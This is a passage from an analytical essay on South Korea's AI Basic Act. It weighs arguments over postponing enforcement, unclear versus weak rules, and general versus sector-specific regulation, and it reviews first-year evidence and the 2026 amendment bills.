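This was premature. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, but the European Parliament and the member states still had to agree, so the original date of August 2026 stood when Lee spoke. He proved right about the direction, however. The amendment that the EU adopted in 2026 moves the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, as Lee Kwang-wook reports.

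Lack of preparation only partly explains the proposal. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were unfinished, which fits Lee's account. But Park also traces the proposal to American criticism of the EU's approach and to a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, in which he argued that burdensome digital rules were harming Europe's competitiveness. Lee might well welcome those motives, but they are not evidence that South Korea was unready.

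South Korea's duties also take less preparation. An EU employer that uses high-risk hiring software has obligations towards applicants, while a South Korean employer has none under the AI Basic Act. The Korean penalties are lighter, and few systems count as high-impact under the ministry's guideline. So even if Europe needed more time because its requirements were heavy, South Korea may not have.

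Lee's case is stronger if it rests on how late the decree and guidelines came. The draft decree was open for comment until 22 December 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*, and government reviews were still to come. In January, The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* reported that one start-up employee had 420 pages of rules and guidelines to work through. Light duties help little if a company cannot tell whether they apply to it. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an assessment from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, also calls the preparations made during 2025 insufficient.

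In its action plan, which Park quotes, the National AI Strategy Committee accepts that developers should have had enough time to prepare after the government settled the final rules. The committee considered deferring the Act, but chose to improve it after it took effect because a deferral would have required consultation with the National Assembly, among other constraints.

The EU's example gives less support for postponing "everything". Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists practices that the EU AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. South Korea has no equivalent bans to postpone. The EU's transparency duties, which resemble South Korea's notice and labelling rules, have applied since 2 August 2026 as planned, according to Lee Kwang-wook. A company that runs a chatbot in both markets must already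 tell European users that they are talking to a machine, but until at least January 2027 it will generally face no fine for failing to tell South Korean users.

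## Where Lee and other critics of the Act disagree

Critics of the AI Basic Act want different and sometimes incompatible changes. Companies asked for more time and clearer duties. Sangchul Park questions whether South Korea should have this kind of general AI law. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, thinks the government has left the Act almost without force. Civil society groups think the Act poorly protects the people AI affects. Lee's position is closest to that of the companies, though not on every point.

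### The need for a general AI law

Park would rather adapt the laws each field already has than pass a general law that applies the same duties to AI in many fields. Under his approach, the financial regulator would deal with loan software and the health ministry with diagnostic software. He finds this approach in Britain, Japan, Singapore and the US federal government, among others.

Park mainly argues that AI causes different harms in different fields, and that these are hard to separate from the harms existing laws already cover. For example, if hiring software and a system that controls a drinking-water plant are both high-impact, the Act requires an explanation plan and human oversight for both. But a rejected applicant needs to know the criteria behind the decision, while someone checking the plant needs safety standards, test procedures and incident logs. A person should be involved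 in each hiring decision, but at the plant it makes more sense for someone to watch the system and step in during an emergency. When the science ministry's leaders asked Park for advice in 2021, he warned that a general law would apply fairness standards to safety problems and safety requirements to problems of rights.

Park adds that the EU needed common rules for its single market, while South Korea did not. He thinks the ministry chose a general law partly to gain authority over AI in competition with other ministries, and partly to win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers. Park himself led a subcommittee of an AI law association whose draft became the prototype for the National AI Strategy Committee's plan to amend the Act, but the ministry he criticises helped fund his research.

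Field-by-field regulation requires ministries to coordinate, and Park himself calls coordination between South Korean agencies relatively weak. He does not propose repealing the Act. He would first amend it to put duties on whoever can best carry them out, and then move towards field-specific rules and international technical standards.

The civil society groups want a stricter general law. They include Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a civic organisation. According to Park, they consider EU-style bans on certain uses of AI essential for the law to protect fundamental rights without gaps. A field-by-field system could well leave such gaps, because a new use of AI may not clearly belong to any ministry.

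A general law can also fail to address a specific harm. In January 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok let people turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Stimson Center notes in its assessment that the AI Basic Act would require only a label on such images and would not protect the victims. A separate law on sexual violence does more because it makes creating sexually explicit deepfakes a crime.

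In June 2024, Lee asked for an AI law that would support the industry and impose a few duties. He agrees with the civil society groups that there should be a law, but wants much less in it. He does not seem to have explained why one law should cover every field, and his earlier reasoning about data supports the opposite view. In 2020 he objected to a single data agency because he thought each kind of data belonged with the policy around it, and Park says much the same about AI. Lee could reconcile the two views by limiting the general law to industry support and a few common duties, but this is an inference.

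### Unclear rules and weak rules

Industry bodies see unclear rules as the greater danger. At a National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025, Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, asked for the Act's support measures to start first and its regulations to follow in stages, with a grace period of two to three years. He argued that South Korea would be the first country to put such a law fully into effect, and that starting with the regulations could burden the whole industry. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* also reports that he worried companies would struggle to respond quickly if officials defined "high-impact" through later rules and interpretations.

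Start-ups gave more concrete examples at a January 2026 roundtable, covered in The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*. Jung Jieun, chief executive of KODIT, said it was extremely difficult to tell whether AI had edited part of a work or generated all of it. Lee Hoyoung of Toonsquare said the boundaries between users, service providers and developers were unclear. A large company can pay lawyers to resolve these questions, but a start-up may have to drop the product or launch it elsewhere. In The Korea Times (2025), industry watchers said regulatory pressure was one reason more Korean AI start-ups were considering Japan, which relies on voluntary rules. One industry official warned that some companies might have to change or suspend services abruptly after 22 January.

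Both articles cite a survey of 101 AI start-ups by Startup Alliance, a start-up support organisation. Only about 2% had a plan for complying with the Act. The Korea Times reports that 48.5% were unfamiliar with the law and unprepared, and another 48.5% knew about it but had not prepared well enough.

The survey is good evidence that these companies were unprepared, but not that the duties are harmful. The start-ups answered before the government had settled the decree and guidelines, so many would have struggled to make a plan whatever the duties were. Some companies without a plan may also have had little to do, since a start-up with an ordinary chatbot may need little more than a notice and a label. Evidence of harm would have to come from compliance costs or from products that companies gave up because of the Act. For the start-ups that did not know the law, a clear explanation might have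 helped as much as a delay.

Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, argues that the rules are too weak. Writing about the draft decree of September 2025, Min calls the framework "largely an empty shell". The government had put off fines that were already low, and it had also kept the Act's reach small:

- The government could have used the decree to add fields to the high-impact list, but added none.
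- It set the computing threshold for the largest models at ten times the European level.
- A company that used another firm's AI did not need to take separate measures if the developer had met its obligations.
- Foreign companies had to appoint a representative only above certain thresholds, such as a million users in South Korea.

Some of this is out of date. Min expected a grace period of several years, but the government has so far promised at least one year. The final guidelines also leave resellers with considerable duties. The point about fines still holds, however. Min concludes that meaningful oversight of AI will have to come from privacy law, which has a strong regulator. Privacy law would not help much with systems that use little personal data, such as those that control a water plant.

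Unclear rules can also weaken the law. At a seminar on 16 November 2026, reported by ZDNet Korea, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a financial company that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The Act covers companies that "provide" AI or services based on it, so the lender could argue that it is not covered because it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them, which would make it hard to challenge the result. Kang did not say this argument was correct, and wanted clearer rules to prevent it. But the argument has some support in the ministry's guideline, which, as Park notes, excludes certain companies that use AI internally for their own products and services.

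Big business has also asked for more precise rules. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries announced 19 proposals for changing the Act, summarised in the Busan Ilbo. The federation wants the law to treat in-house AI differently from commercial services, unless the in-house AI is high-impact. This could spare routine office tools but not loan screening. The federation also wants a narrower definition of generative AI, because the present one might cover systems that only predict a score or probability.

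One of the federation's proposals would require developers to give information to companies that build on their AI. At present, developers need only make an effort to do so. In return, the federation would drop the requirement to publish details of how companies manage high-impact AI.

Lee does not seem to have compared the two dangers publicly, but he probably worries more about unclear rules, since he objected to unreliable or unfinished guidelines in both 2020 and 2025. Min's argument is a problem for him too, because his case for freer use of data rested partly on heavy fines. The AI Basic Act has no heavy fines, so he cannot defend light regulation of AI in the same way.

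Lee also has an institutional link to the internet industry through the Korea University centre he has headed, which held a seminar on data and very large AI models with the Korea Internet Corporations Association in 2023. According to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Competing Globally in AI, European-Style Regulations Not Suitable*, one professor called for an American approach with almost no regulation. Another doubted that the government could do much with a disclosed algorithm, which resembles Lee's argument in 2021. An official from the privacy regulator disagreed, and warned that after-the-fact regulation alone could make users more anxious and shrink the market. The article does not quote Lee, so the seminar is not evidence of his views.

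### Investigation before serious harm

Industry fears that a competitor could trigger an early investigation by filing a false complaint. But in a 2025 recommendation to the Speaker of the National Assembly, the National Human Rights Commission objected to postponing enforcement.

The case for investigating early is that people often cannot see the harm. An applicant rejected by biased hiring software may get the same letter as every other rejected applicant. Since the notice about AI goes to the employer, the applicant may not know enough to complain. A regulator that waits for evidence of serious harm may wait a long time.

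Jeon Chang-bae, who heads an AI ethics association, also argues for prevention in a December 2026 interview with Pressian. He cites cheating with AI in the national university entrance exam. Despite warnings about devices such as smart glasses, the authorities produced measures only a week before the exam, and the public lost trust in its fairness. Jeon disagrees with Lee over enforcement and considers the Act's penalties far too light. But their positions are closer than this suggests, because Jeon would start with voluntary guidelines and use the law where these cannot prevent harm.

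AI agents make the timing more important. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service told the November seminar that an agent can take many steps quickly, so a check afterwards may come too late. Requiring a person to approve every step would defeat the purpose of using the agent. Jeong wants rules that separate actions needing approval from those an agent can take alone, and records that investigators can use to reconstruct an accident. But Jeong also wants the social and economic effects of any new regulation assessed before the Assembly passes it.

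Lee has proposed postponing even fact-finding. His exception for deliberate or grossly negligent conduct that creates serious risk would presumably allow some investigations before anyone is harmed. His proposal conflicts most with the demands of human rights bodies in cases of ordinary carelessness or unnoticed bias. The Stimson Center's assessment suggests a middle course, with phased enforcement and higher fines instead of a longer grace period.

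### Evidence from the first year

The limited evidence since January 2026 supports the complaint about unclear rules. By September the science ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about the transparency duties and 117 about whether a system was high-impact, according to the Electronic Times. These figures don't measure how much the uncertainty costs companies. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the newspaper that people could interpret "significant impact" differently, and wanted binding law to settle the criteria.

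The ministry also opened an online service for requests to confirm whether a system is high-impact. Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer who advises businesses, warns that a slow answer from the ministry could delay a launch. He tells companies to keep the reasons for their own assessment on file, even if they decide that the rules do not apply.

There seem to be no public figures on how many companies have requested confirmation, how many investigations the ministry has opened or how many services companies have delayed, so it is unclear whether the suspensions that industry predicted have happened. A low number of investigations would be weak evidence of compliance, because the ministry has promised to limit them during the grace period.

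The government was not fully ready either. By late October it had not issued two notices on how to carry out the duties for high-impact AI and very large models, although it had announced drafts in March and July. 최 (2026) reports in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"* that all eight employees handling high-impact AI at the National Information Society Agency also had other duties. Both facts support Lee's view that guidelines and institutions should be ready before enforcement begins.

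Other figures support the case for stronger oversight. 박 (2026), in *생성형AI 위험 제보 387건...사업자 4곳 중 3곳은 '무응답'*, describes a government platform that received 387 reports of risks from generative AI, including privacy violations and false information about medicines. Companies did not answer three quarters of the reports the government passed on to them. This is a reason to doubt that companies will deal with problems without pressure from a regulator, though it does not prove that they broke the AI Basic Act.

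### The 2026 bills and the committee's plan

Of the nine amendment bills from the summer of 2026, some would relax the Act and others would extend it. Besides the bill on training data, 안 describes these proposals:

| Main sponsor | Proposed change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | Companies set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems | Adds duties |
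| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | Companies need not label simple editing help | Reduces duties |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | Public bodies review security before using AI, control access and prevent data leaks | Adds duties |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Developers add machine-readable marks and service companies add visible ones | Divides a duty |
| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | The state designates and manages models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety | Adds controls |
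| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | High-impact AI includes systems that strongly influence how employers assign work or manage staff | Widens coverage |

Another bill would add children and teenagers to the groups the Act treats as vulnerable to AI. Members of the Democratic Party proposed both lighter labelling and new controls on agents, so the disagreement does not follow party lines. The bill on agents also covers risks that the present categories largely miss. For example, an agent with access to a company's email and payments could cause damage even if it works outside the listed high-impact fields and runs on a model below the computing threshold. Lee does not seem to have commented on these bills, and it is unclear from his call for minimum regulation which of them he would support.

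On 7 August seven of the nine bills were before the science and technology committee, and two were still in their public notice period. In late September the committee was still reviewing the proposal to divide labelling duties. None of the nine seems to have become law by early December.

On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework to make AI legislation more consistent. 조 reports that Ha Jung-woo, the committee's standing vice-chair, said members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 AI bills, at more than four times the monthly rate of the previous Assembly. The framework prioritises amending the AI Basic Act and other existing laws over writing new ones, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026). Defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, will have separate legislation.

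This framework is a compromise between a general law and Park's field-by-field approach. The AI Basic Act stays at the centre, but ministries can deal with AI through the laws they already administer. The framework may reduce overlap, but it does not settle how strict the rules should be. Its influence on the Assembly may also be limited, because it sets a direction for ministries and most bills come from lawmakers. Park cites an OECD figure that the executive initiates only 6% of South Korea's primary laws. He also notes that ministries often leave it to lawmakers to introduce legislation, which avoids steps such as a regulatory impact assessment. The framework could therefore affect more bills than the 6% figure suggests.
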